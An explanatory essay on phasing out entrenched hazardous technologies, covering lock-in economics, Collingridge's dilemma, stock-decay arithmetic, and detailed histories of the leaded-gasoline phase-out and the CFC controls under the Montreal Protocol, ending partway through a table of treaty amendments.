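# Phase-outs of deeply embedded hazardous technologies

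## Why a harmful technology in wide use is hard to remove

In the twentieth century, whole industries came to depend on substances that proved dangerous. Refiners added lead to gasoline, manufacturers filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), builders put asbestos into roofs and pipe insulation, and farmers sprayed the insecticide DDT. Governments have since withdrawn these products, some almost entirely and others only in part, usually over decades. It is a newer question whether anyone could withdraw AI systems in the same way once organisations and states depend on them, and it is hard to answer without knowing how the older withdrawals worked.

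These products were all harmful, and they were all embedded, meaning that people had built other equipment, firms and habits around them. Removing an embedded technology means changing those too. For example, a refrigerator's compressor, seals and lubricating oil, and its repairer's training, all suit a particular refrigerant gas, and a new gas may need new versions of each.

### Bans, phase-outs and phase-downs

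A ban forbids something from a given date. A phase-out is a scheduled reduction of production or use to zero, apart from any listed exemptions, and a ban is often its last step. *From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) counts bans as one of several instruments of a phase-out, alongside taxes, the removal of subsidies and performance standards. A phase-down is a weaker commitment, a scheduled or promised reduction that doesn't have to reach zero. Unlike a phase-out, it may never lead to a date after which a producer who carries on is breaking a rule. At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, governments argued over which of the two terms to use for coal power and settled on "phase-down".

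Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, in *Phase-out*, reviewed 870 papers on phase-outs going back to 1970 and found that 61% dealt with substances such as lead and flame retardants, 31% with technologies such as nuclear plants and light bulbs, and 5% with processes such as the burning of crop residues. Voluntary and market-based schemes appear more often in the recent papers, but researchers have described phase-out as dependent on state authority throughout the fifty years. A later government can cancel a phase-out that an earlier one ordered. Sweden adopted a nuclear phase-out and later reversed it, which Rinscheid and colleagues give as an example of what can happen when a government pursues a phase-out without policies that encourage alternatives.

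Few phase-outs cover every use. An exemption (in EU law, a derogation) allows a use to continue after the general ban, as when health agencies spray DDT indoors against malarial mosquitoes. A substitute is whatever replaces the withdrawn technology, whether another substance, another process or doing without. Steel shot, for example, is a substitute for lead shot in hunting. Sometimes the substitute later proves harmful as well, which is called regrettable substitution. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators don't deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat. A substitute can also become hard to remove. Rinscheid and colleagues point out that Britain stopped using coal in its power stations, but much of the surrounding system still supports the wide use of natural gas.

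### Increasing returns and lock-in

The standard economic account of why people stay with an established technology comes from W. Brian Arthur. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) examines increasing returns, where each adoption of a technology makes the next more attractive. In most textbook markets, by contrast, each purchase makes inputs scarcer and the product less attractive to the next buyer. Increasing returns can arise because engineers learn from use and improve the design, or because the technology is a convention that is useful only if others follow it. Arthur's simplest example is an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Before long, everyone drives on the same side. Accidents, such as a dog running into the road, determine which side that is, and afterwards a modest inducement will not get individual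 drivers to switch.

In Arthur's formal model, people replace their worn-out equipment one at a time, in random order, with one of two technologies, A or B, and then keep what they chose. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A and half (type S) prefer B. For a person of type S, A is worth a + s × n(A) and B is worth b + s × n(B), where n(A) and n(B) count the earlier adopters of each, s is the value that each earlier adopter adds, and b is larger than a. This person chooses A instead of B once A's lead, n(A) − n(B), exceeds (b − a)/s. Type R likewise chooses B once B's lead is large enough. While the lead stays between these two thresholds, each choice moves it up or down by one at random. It eventually crosses one of them, and from then on everyone chooses the leading technology. Arthur calls this lock-in.

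A technology in wide use is hard to remove when each adopter makes it more valuable to the next. In a hypothetical market, each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. Some buyers prefer A and others prefer B, and each values their favourite at 5 more than the other. Once A is six adopters ahead, everyone chooses A. When A is 105 ahead, even buyers who prefer B gain 100 more from A (105 − 5). A subsidy of 10 for B would then change nobody's choice. It would take more than 100 to move anyone, and that threshold rises by one with each further adopter of A. A subsidy of more than 110 would move everyone at once. A small tax on a harmful technology may therefore have no visible effect for years, while a large tax or a ban stops new purchases. Arthur concludes that success depends almost entirely on timing, and that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the market at the outset.

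Arthur's model produces an all-or-nothing result partly because it has only two types of adopter. He notes that if every adopter is different, the sharp thresholds become a gradual shift, and that if the gains from learning eventually run out, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. He also thought the most common case in practice was more ordinary than his model. People adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, users and their machinery have adapted to it. One of his examples was the narrow gauge of British railways. With a hazardous technology, conditions change when someone discovers the hazard.

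Other economists have doubted that lock-in is common. Margolis complained that this literature treats network effects uncritically and so, unsurprisingly, finds market failures. An encyclopedia entry hosted by FindLaw defines lock-in narrowly, requiring that a better alternative exists, that people know about it, and that switching would not cost much. Few cases would meet this definition, since people usually switch when the cost is low. But this dispute is about whether buyers end up with something worse for themselves. Leaded gasoline could have been an excellent choice for every motorist who bought it and still have poisoned other people's children. Arthur's more modest claim, that users who have adapted to a technology will not leave it for a small inducement, is enough to explain why hazardous products persist, and the objection does not apply to it.

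### Harm that appears late, and Collingridge's dilemma

Lock-in is a greater problem because people often learn of a technology's harm only after lock-in has set in. Latency, the time between exposure and visible damage, is commonly several decades for asbestos, so a man who sawed insulation board at twenty may fall ill at sixty. A regulator who wants to act needs a harm signal, a measurement that ties damage to a particular technology, such as lead in blood or ozone over Antarctica. When latency is long, the clearest signals come late.

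David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that avoiding a technology's bad effects requires someone to know that it has or will have them while it can still be changed. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets this argument out as a formal dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify changing it. In Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He used the motor car as an example. In 1908 its design and the rules for its use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the fuel. Seventy years later people knew about these harms, but the car had become hard to change.

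Collingridge argued that technologies are hard to control late mainly because of what he called entrenchment. They come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, relate this to Arthur's lock-in and point out other obstacles he identified that later writers have tended to overlook. One is competition, because firms or countries racing to perfect one technology stop looking at alternatives. Another is scale, for which Collingridge listed the warning signs as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Such systems are cheap to run while the original decision looks right, but very expensive to correct if it proves wrong.

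Collingridge's own answer was to stop relying on prediction and prefer corrigible decisions, meaning ones where people can discover a mistake quickly and correct it at little cost. Croy objects that the cost of corrigibility is as unknowable at the start as the harm. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of a programme to monitor air pollution, so nobody could have said how much flexibility was worth paying for. He also rejects the sharp division between an ignorant early period and an informed late one. People learn about a technology's effects gradually, and the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. The first objection seems right, but it weakens only Collingridge's remedy, not his diagnosis. The second is more serious, because it means there may be a middle period when people know enough to act and can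 still do so cheaply.

Irish Environment's review of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection of case histories, describes twenty-six situations in which regulators did not act, or have yet to act, on early warnings that have since proved accurate or are now proving so. As its title suggests, the collection is hardly a random sample, so it cannot be used to estimate how often early warnings come true. The reviewer puts most of the blame for inaction in these cases on lobbying by vested interests rather than on ignorance.

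### Who pays and who gains

Lobbying of this kind is to be expected, given how the costs are distributed. According to the European Environment Agency's *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, the costs of preventing harm are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign to someone, while the costs of failing to prevent it are vaguer, more widely spread and slower to appear. Suppose a ban would cost three producers $100 million each and save 60 million people an average of $10 each in illness costs. The ban is clearly worthwhile, since it would save the public $600 million and cost producers $300 million. Yet each producer has good reason to spend tens of millions fighting it, while the average member of the public has reason to spend at most $10 supporting it. In practice, the public's incentive is even weaker, because most of the people a ban protects never learn that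 they would otherwise have fallen ill.

People other than shareholders also lose from phase-outs. The losses often come immediately and fall on particular places, such as a mining district or a town with one factory. Rinscheid and colleagues warn that phase-outs can deepen existing inequalities and feed a political backlash. Producers opposing a ban can find allies in these places, and those allies have a real grievance.

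Money also affects the evidence, because producers can pay for research and scattered victims mostly cannot. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge argued that bias among experts goes undetected partly because of unequal funding, official secrecy and, in some fields, deference to a few leading figures. He had in mind environmental lead in the 1930s, when the leading authority's findings determined an exposure limit that was wrong. Concentrated costs can thus prolong the period of ignorance that Collingridge's dilemma takes as given.

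### What a ban leaves in place

Even if a government overcomes these obstacles and production stops, much of the hazard may remain. A ban can end production overnight, but it does not remove the installed stock, which is the hazardous material already in buildings, pipes, machines or products. (For ozone-depleting substances, the amount produced but not yet released to the air is called the bank.) The remaining stock matters far more for some technologies than for others. Motorists burn gasoline within weeks or months of its leaving the refinery, whereas an asbestos-cement roof can stay in place for half a century.

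A simple model gives a sense of the time involved. Let S be the stock, P the amount produced each year, and 40 years the mean life of an item. If items retire at random, a fortieth of whatever remains goes each year, so the stock changes at the rate P − S/40. With steady production it settles where the two terms balance, at S = 40P, or forty years' worth of output. Now set P to zero. The share of the stock left after t years is

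share left = exp(−t/40)

After 20 years, exp(−0.5), or 61%, of the stock remains. Half is gone after about 28 years, and nine tenths after 92 years.

The longer a harm takes to appear, the larger the stock of the technology when a phase-out begins. If production runs at a constant rate from the beginning and the harm takes 30 years to appear, the stock will already have reached about 21 years' worth of output by then.

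By the same arithmetic, if production falls in a straight line to zero over ten years instead of stopping at once, 69% of the original stock is still in place at year 20, rather than 61%. Those eight percentage points might mean a great many more people exposed, but a removal programme makes a much larger difference. If crews remove a further 5% of the remaining stock each year, on top of ordinary retirement, the rate of loss triples from 1/40 to 3/40, and the share left after t years becomes exp(−3t/40).

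| Years after production stops | Share left, ordinary retirement only | Share left, with a 5% removal programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 47% |
| 20 | 61% | 22% |
| 40 | 37% | 5% |
| 60 | 22% | 1% |

These figures depend on the assumption that retirement is random, which gives the curve its long tail. If every item lasted exactly 40 years and their ages were evenly spread, half the stock would be left after 20 years and none after 40. Real stocks probably fall between the two but vary a good deal. People replace machines on a rough schedule, while a pipe inside a wall stays until it leaks or the building is demolished.

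In the model, an item also counts as gone once it leaves service, even if its hazardous material still exists. Demolishing a roof that was doing little harm in place can fill the air with fibres, and a scrapped refrigerator will release its gas unless someone drains it first.

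## Leaded gasoline: from factory deaths in the 1920s to the last pump in 2021

Drivers somewhere in the world could buy leaded gasoline from 1923 until 2021, although lead should have been one of the easier hazards to remove. Gasoline is burned soon after it is sold, so cars stop emitting lead soon after refiners stop adding it. But engines, refineries and a body of industry-funded science had all developed around the additive, and these took much longer to change than the fuel did.

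### What lead did in an engine

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and then lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but it can make the mixture ignite too early. Sutton's *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* describes the resulting knocking noise, lost efficiency, and engine damage. A fuel's octane rating measures its resistance to knock. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid whose molecule has one lead atom bonded to four ethyl groups, raises that rating. The molecule breaks apart in the hot cylinder and forms fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the reactions that cause knock. Most of the lead then leaves through the exhaust pipe.

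Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) discovered in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead reduces engine knock. Treating a gallon of gasoline took two to four grams, which cost about a cent. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded fuel could take a fifth of the American market at 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM, DuPont (which owned part of GM) and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation.

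Other ways to stop knock already existed. A blend with 10–20% alcohol worked as well as lead, and Standard Oil's own benzene blend sold so well around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with the leaded product. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, write that refiners chose lead because it was cheaper than alcohol and because people did not know its dangers. The explanation about cost seems right. Kovarik gives evidence that substitutes worked, but not that they would have cost as little. The explanation about ignorance is wrong, at least for the people in charge, because chemists and physiologists at several universities had warned Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, before the fuel went on sale.

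### The deaths of 1923–24 and the Surgeon General's conference

The concentrated additive was far more dangerous than the diluted fuel. Between batches, workers opened the reactors and pushed the semi-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots, breathing the vapour. In October 1924, men at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Kovarik's figures for all the plants add up to at least 19 deaths, but his later Scroll.in article gives 17, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) lists 11. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel.

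On 20 May 1925 the US Public Health Service held a conference in Washington for more than a hundred people from industry and public health. The organisers had expected it to last four or five days, but closed it after one because they had decided that rival additives were outside its scope. Kettering told the meeting that refiners had no other way to get the same results from most of their fuel. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an authority on industrial lead poisoning, urged the companies to drop lead and look for an alternative.

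A committee of six medical experts then studied garage and filling-station workers in Ohio. They found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of poisoning. To estimate the wider public's exposure, they relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Their estimate was much too low, because an engine may retain lead at first but cannot keep storing most of it for years. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and called for the investigation to continue, but independent research stalled for about forty years.

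This episode fits Collingridge's dilemma only in part. Leaded gasoline had been on sale for two years, several governments had already stopped its sale, and experts had described the likely harm. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". The critics' forecast was good, but they had no measurements of people in the street.

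### Kehoe's burden of proof and Patterson's clean laboratory

Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, also ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. For four decades he argued that lead in the body is natural, that people excrete it about as fast as they absorb it, and that it is harmless below a threshold far above the public's levels. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) in adults and 60 in children. By this argument, critics had to prove harm at ordinary exposures before anyone limited the fuel. That was very hard to do while his laboratory and others with industry money did most of the research.

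His argument also had a logical flaw. Finding lead in everyone shows that exposure is normal, but it could be normal because everyone is breathing exhaust. To find out, somebody had to measure how much lead there was before industry.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the problem by accident. He was working out the age of the Earth from meteorites, in which uranium decays into lead at a known rate, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. His basic method was isotope dilution, in which a chemist adds a known quantity of one lead isotope to a sample, measures the new ratio of isotopes, and calculates how much lead the sample originally held. The method works only if very little lead gets in during handling. If a rock contains 1 nanogram of lead and handling adds 9, a careless laboratory will report 10,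 and it will report 9 for a rock with none. Patterson therefore cleaned his equipment and air unusually thoroughly and ran the procedure without a sample to measure how much lead the laboratory added.

In 1965 Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for a natural background. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Both testified at Senate hearings in 1966. Patterson lost research funding because of his position, but ice cores and ocean sediments later supported his findings.

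Patterson had shown that the lead levels considered normal were not natural, but he had not measured how much illness they caused or how much blood lead would fall if refiners used less lead. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, supplied some of the missing evidence in the 1970s. He and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren and found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, after allowing for social class and other factors.

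### Catalytic converters and the 1973 rules

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three exhaust pollutants, but not lead, by 90%. GM, which had by then sold its share of Ethyl, proposed to comply with catalytic converters, in which platinum speeds up the breakdown of exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so cars with converters needed unleaded fuel.

To protect catalytic converters from lead, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule in January 1973 that required filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline. It also required cars with converters to have fuel inlets that accepted only the nozzle of an unleaded pump. These measures did not limit lead in the fuel of older cars, so the EPA wrote a separate health rule, which it issued late in 1973 after a court gave it thirty days to decide. That rule required refiners to reduce the average lead content of all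 their gasoline from about 2.2 grams a gallon to 0.5 over five years.

Bridbord and Hanson (2009), two junior officials who drafted the regulation, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that many public-health scientists opposed them too. The scientists feared that regulating gasoline would draw money and attention away from lead paint, which caused the worst poisonings. Opponents also asked why the country needed a health rule when new cars would need unleaded fuel anyway. The EPA answered that old cars would stay on the road for years, and that somebody might invent a clean engine that tolerated lead. Industry witnesses said as many as 50 refineries could close. According to Bridbord and Hanson, one small, old refinery did, purportedly because of the rules.

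The EPA left Patterson's work out of its main case. His results did not show what effect a given number of grams of lead per gallon would have, and officials feared that a successful attack on one famous scientist would defeat the whole rule. They relied instead on a wider set of studies, particularly of children exposed to lead in dirt and dust near roads.

### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

The additive makers sued. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health", and the court had to decide how much proof those words required. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), two of three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down. They wanted the EPA to show with facts that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount was a significant hazard to a substantial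 part of the population.

All nine judges then reheard the case, and in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) they upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a person can be in danger without ever coming to harm, so a law about endangerment lets an agency act on a significant risk. He also rejected the demand to consider lead from gasoline alone. People take in lead from food, paint and air, and once it is in the blood nobody can tell which source caused the damage. Requiring separate proof against each source could leave all of them unregulated.

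This removed the burden of proof that had protected the product since the 1920s. One changed vote would have kept that burden in place, at least under that statute.

### The blood-lead survey of 1976–80

The strongest evidence of harm came from a general health survey, the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. Kathryn Mahaffey of the Food and Drug Administration had asked its organisers to measure lead as well. Between February 1976 and February 1980, staff visited 64 areas and took blood from a sample representing the American population aged six months to 74 years.

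In 1983, Joseph Annest and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that average blood lead had fallen by about 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL. Bridbord and Hanson reproduce the comparison with gasoline, in which blood lead falls in parallel with the amount of lead refiners used.

The lead industry objected that the survey was not designed to measure a trend. Staff visited each area only once, so the people tested in 1980 lived in different places from those tested in 1976, and place or season might explain the fall. Food and paint might also have been getting safer. In reply, Annest and his colleagues adjusted for region, season, income, age, race and community size, and the fall remained. Outside statisticians who reviewed the work for the EPA agreed that the fall was real and that gasoline was a plausible cause, though they noted that a correlation could not prove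 it.

The objection about other sources is partly right, since Bridbord and Hanson accept that cleaner food and less exposure to paint contributed to the longer decline. But old paint stays in houses for more than four years and few adults eat it, yet blood lead fell among adults as well as children. Researchers have since found the same close relationship on six continents, in countries that removed lead in different years, which is hard to explain by one survey's travel schedule.

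### Why refiners changed sides, and how they traded lead

The EPA postponed its limits several times, and the standards for individual refineries took effect only in October 1979. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review that was widely expected to weaken them, but in October 1982 the agency tightened them instead. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, gives two reasons. The public strongly opposed deregulation, and although the industry had opposed limits for decades, refiners that had already bought equipment for making unleaded gasoline did not want rivals to escape the same expense. Newell and Rogers also cite new health evidence.

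The 1982 rule set a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline and let refiners trade allowances. A refinery's allowance was the limit multiplied by its leaded output, and it could sell whatever it did not use. For example, a large refinery that makes 100 million gallons at 0.9 grams per gallon uses 90 million grams of its 110 million gram allowance and can sell the other 20 million. A small refinery that makes 50 million gallons at 1.5 grams per gallon needs 75 million grams but has an allowance of 55 million, so it buys the 20 million. Together, the two refineries average 1.1 grams per gallon. At a cent a gram, a little above the usual price at the time, the small refinery pays $200,000 and puts off buying new equipment.

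Trading covered 7% of the lead in 1983 and more than half by 1987. When the EPA announced much lower limits in 1985, it also let refiners save unused allowances for later, and they banked 10.6 billion grams. Newell and Rogers conclude that this saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

The scheme had a loophole. Because the allowance depended on gallons, anyone could create credits to sell by adding alcohol to leaded fuel, which increased its volume. By early 1986 about 600 such blenders, many of them large service stations, were sending error-filled reports to the EPA. The blenders did dilute lead cheaply, but the agency had planned to supervise only about 250 refineries.

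### From 1.1 grams to none

In March 1985 the EPA announced that it would cut the limit on lead in leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 that July and to 0.1 in January 1986. Its economists had compared the refiners' costs with several kinds of benefit in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985). Newell and Rogers summarise the estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars.

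| Estimated effect of the 0.1-gram limit in 1986 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of replacing the lost octane | 608 |
| Benefit: less vehicle maintenance | about 900 |
| Benefit: children's medical care and remedial teaching | about 600 |
| Benefit: less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Benefit: better fuel economy | about 200 |
| Benefit: lower blood pressure in middle-aged men | more than 5,000 |

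The blood-pressure estimate was the largest and the least certain, but without it the benefits still came to about $1.9 billion, three times the cost. Lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, and the savings on maintenance alone exceeded the cost to refiners, so the rule was justified even without counting any health benefits. The estimate for children was probably too low because it included medical bills and extra teaching but not the value of a child's lost abilities. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985) reports that the agency expected to spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986.

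Joel Schwartz, the analysis's lead author, later argued that it had removed cost as an issue and left only timing to debate. Schwartz (1994) contrasts this with the housing department's failure to get leaded paint out of homes. Analysis probably did help, but the EPA had to change what a few hundred refineries did, while the housing department had to deal with paint already on the walls of millions of homes.

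The agency did not lower the limit below 0.1 grams a gallon because some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valves. According to *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, tests showed that they needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams a gallon. By 1995 leaded fuel was 0.6% of sales, and the Clean Air Act banned it for road vehicles from 1 January 1996.

Newell and Rogers attribute about 36% of the reduction between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refiners. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that could not use leaded gasoline. A law about other pollutants deserves part of the credit, because it required catalytic converters, which lead destroys. Without converters, the health rule, which had survived in court by one vote, would have had to produce much more of the reduction.

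To replace the octane that lead had provided, refiners changed their processing and used additives such as MTBE, which made up for about a third of the octane lost in the last stage of the phase-out. MTBE was a regrettable substitution because it later leaked from storage tanks into groundwater, though it did much less harm than lead had. Some of the old lead remains in city soil, where children can swallow it with dust.

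### The global campaign

In 2002, when 117 countries still used leaded gasoline, governments, oil companies and campaigners formed the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles under UNEP. Other countries had long since solved the technical problem, but EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* describes governments that had already decided to act and were unsure how to do it or how it would affect their refineries and older cars.

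The partnership made the most progress where it could avoid refineries. Lobet (2021), in *Finally, the end of leaded gas*, recounts how Rob de Jong's team at UNEP approached Kenya, which had a refinery, through Rwanda, Burundi, Uganda and Tanzania, which did not. These importers could switch suppliers at little cost, and they told Kenya they would buy elsewhere unless it sold them unleaded fuel. By 2006 all of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded gasoline. The partnership had hoped to end its use worldwide by the end of 2008, but the last countries took until 2021.

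One obstacle to the phase-out was Innospec, formerly Octel, the last maker of tetraethyl lead. In 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. It was fined $12.7 million in the British case. De Jong explains that a refinery with a large stockpile would have a stake in keeping up demand for leaded fuel. Algeria's state oil company stopped making leaded gasoline in September 2020, and the country's last pumps stopped selling it in July 2021.

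### Does the phase-out save 1.2 million lives a year?

When Algeria stopped selling leaded gasoline in 2021, UNEP said that bans on leaded fuel prevent 1.2 million premature deaths a year, citing a study from California State University. The figure covers all the bans since the 1970s, compared with a world that had kept using leaded fuel. Some coverage implied that it was the result of Algeria's decision alone, which is impossible because only about 200,000 people die in Algeria each year from all causes.

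An older estimate gives a rough check on UNEP's number. Type Investigations (2000) cites a 1985 EPA study that put deaths from lead-related heart disease at up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. The country then had about 240 million people. At that rate, the world's 7.9 billion people in 2021 would have had up to about 165,000 such deaths a year, roughly a seventh of UNEP's number.

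UNEP's figure could still be right despite the gap, because the EPA's work on blood pressure concentrated on middle-aged men, and later research has found heart damage at lower levels of lead than anyone studied in 1985. But this check also assumes that everyone in the world would have had the same exposure as an American, which is a high estimate for countries with few cars. The same study also estimates that the bans prevent 58 million crimes a year, which depends on a disputed link between childhood lead and adult violence. The phase-out very probably prevents hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, and 1.2 million is possible, but that figure comes from a model and deserves less confidence than the fall in blood lead, which researchers measured directly.

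### Aviation fuel

Small aircraft with piston engines are the main remaining users of leaded gasoline. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* mentions this exemption in a footnote. The standard grade, 100LL, may contain about 2.1 grams of lead a gallon, nearly as much as the average American car's fuel in 1973. The EPA estimates that these aircraft account for about 70% of the lead still entering the country's air. In October 2023 the agency formally found that their emissions endanger public health, under wording descended from the clause the judges argued over in 1976.

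Leaded aviation gasoline remains legal and widely used in late 2026. High-compression aircraft engines need its octane to prevent knock, which is more dangerous in the air than on the road. Regulators must also approve any new fuel for the aircraft that will burn it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry aim to phase out leaded fuel by the end of 2030. A 2024 law requires airports that sold it in 2022 to keep it available until then, unless they offer an approved unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft. The FAA approved one candidate, G100UL, in 2022, but some owners have reported damage to paint and tank sealant, which the manufacturer disputes.

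## CFCs: how the Montreal Protocol ended legal production

Thomas Midgley, whose team had put lead into gasoline, also developed the gases that later damaged the ozone layer. In 1928 GM's refrigerator business, Frigidaire, wanted a coolant that was neither toxic nor flammable. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks had killed people. Midgley and two colleagues proposed a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine now known as CFC-12. It doesn't burn and has very low toxicity, and GM and DuPont sold it as Freon.

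Nobody had warned Midgley against CFCs, as chemists had against tetraethyl lead, and CFCs made refrigerators much safer. Manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean circuit boards. By 1974 factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12. Buyers liked CFCs because they react with almost nothing, but this also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and CFC-12 lasts about a century in the air.

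### How one chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules

An ozone molecule is three oxygen atoms joined together. Most ozone is in the stratosphere, between roughly 15 and 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. CFCs take years to drift up that far. Once they are high enough, ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which starts a cycle of two reactions:

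Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions. First, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving a molecule of ordinary oxygen. The ClO then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces a second molecule of ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine to react again. The cycle stops when the chlorine becomes bound in a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride, but later reactions can release it.

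By the usual estimate, one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. At that rate a kilogram of CFC-12 could destroy about 80 tonnes of ozone. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer gets thinner but doesn't vanish.

### The 1974 hypothesis and the aerosol ban

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, investigated what would eventually happen to it. They could find no process that removed CFCs in the lower atmosphere. They argued in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs would break up in the stratosphere, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone.

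Producers replied that this was an untested hypothesis, and in fact nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The forecasts also changed as chemists revised their estimates of reaction speeds. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979 and 2–4% in 1984.

The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, with exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use and were the easiest use to replace. Hydrocarbon propellants such as butane were cheaper, pumps and roll-on sticks worked for many products, and many customers had already stopped buying the cans. The ban came in a middle period of the kind Croy's criticism of Collingridge allows for, when acting is still easy. But only a few other countries followed. CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing, and by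 the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

### The ozone hole and the 1987 flights

Evidence of harm came from Antarctica, where no forecaster had expected it. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s, using an instrument that compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone over Halley had fallen by about 40%, from around 300 Dobson units to below 200. At ground-level pressure, 300 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer 3 millimetres thick. NASA's software had flagged similar satellite readings as possible errors. When NASA scientists checked the readings, they found the loss covered the whole continent.

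Some scientists thought the cause was weather, with ozone-poor air rising from below. Others suspected nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity. A third group, including Susan Solomon of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), thought chlorine was destroying the ozone through reactions that depended on the cold. In winter, winds circling Antarctica, called the polar vortex, trap air that becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Stable chlorine compounds react on the cloud particles to produce chlorine gas, which spring sunlight splits into atoms that attack ozone.

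To test these explanations, NASA flew a high-altitude aircraft from Chile into the vortex in August and September 1987. James Anderson of Harvard had built an instrument for it to measure chlorine monoxide. In late August, chlorine monoxide inside the vortex was already very high, while most of the ozone was still there. By mid-September much of that ozone was gone, and on each crossing into the depleted air, chlorine monoxide rose where ozone fell. Upwelling air could have lowered the ozone but would not have produced so much reactive chlorine beforehand.

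The clearest results from these flights came on 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The negotiators had therefore agreed to cut CFCs before the cause of the ozone hole was settled. Like the judges who upheld the American lead rule in 1976, they acted on a serious risk without waiting for proof of harm.

### What the treaty required

The original treaty only required developed countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989 and halve it by 1998. At later meetings, the parties agreed to a phase-out.

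| Meeting | Target for CFCs in developed countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by 1998 | Freeze on halons (used in fire extinguishers); trade limits; ten-year delay for developing countries |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Multilateral Fund; zero by 2010 in developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 | First limits on HCFCs, the early substitutes |

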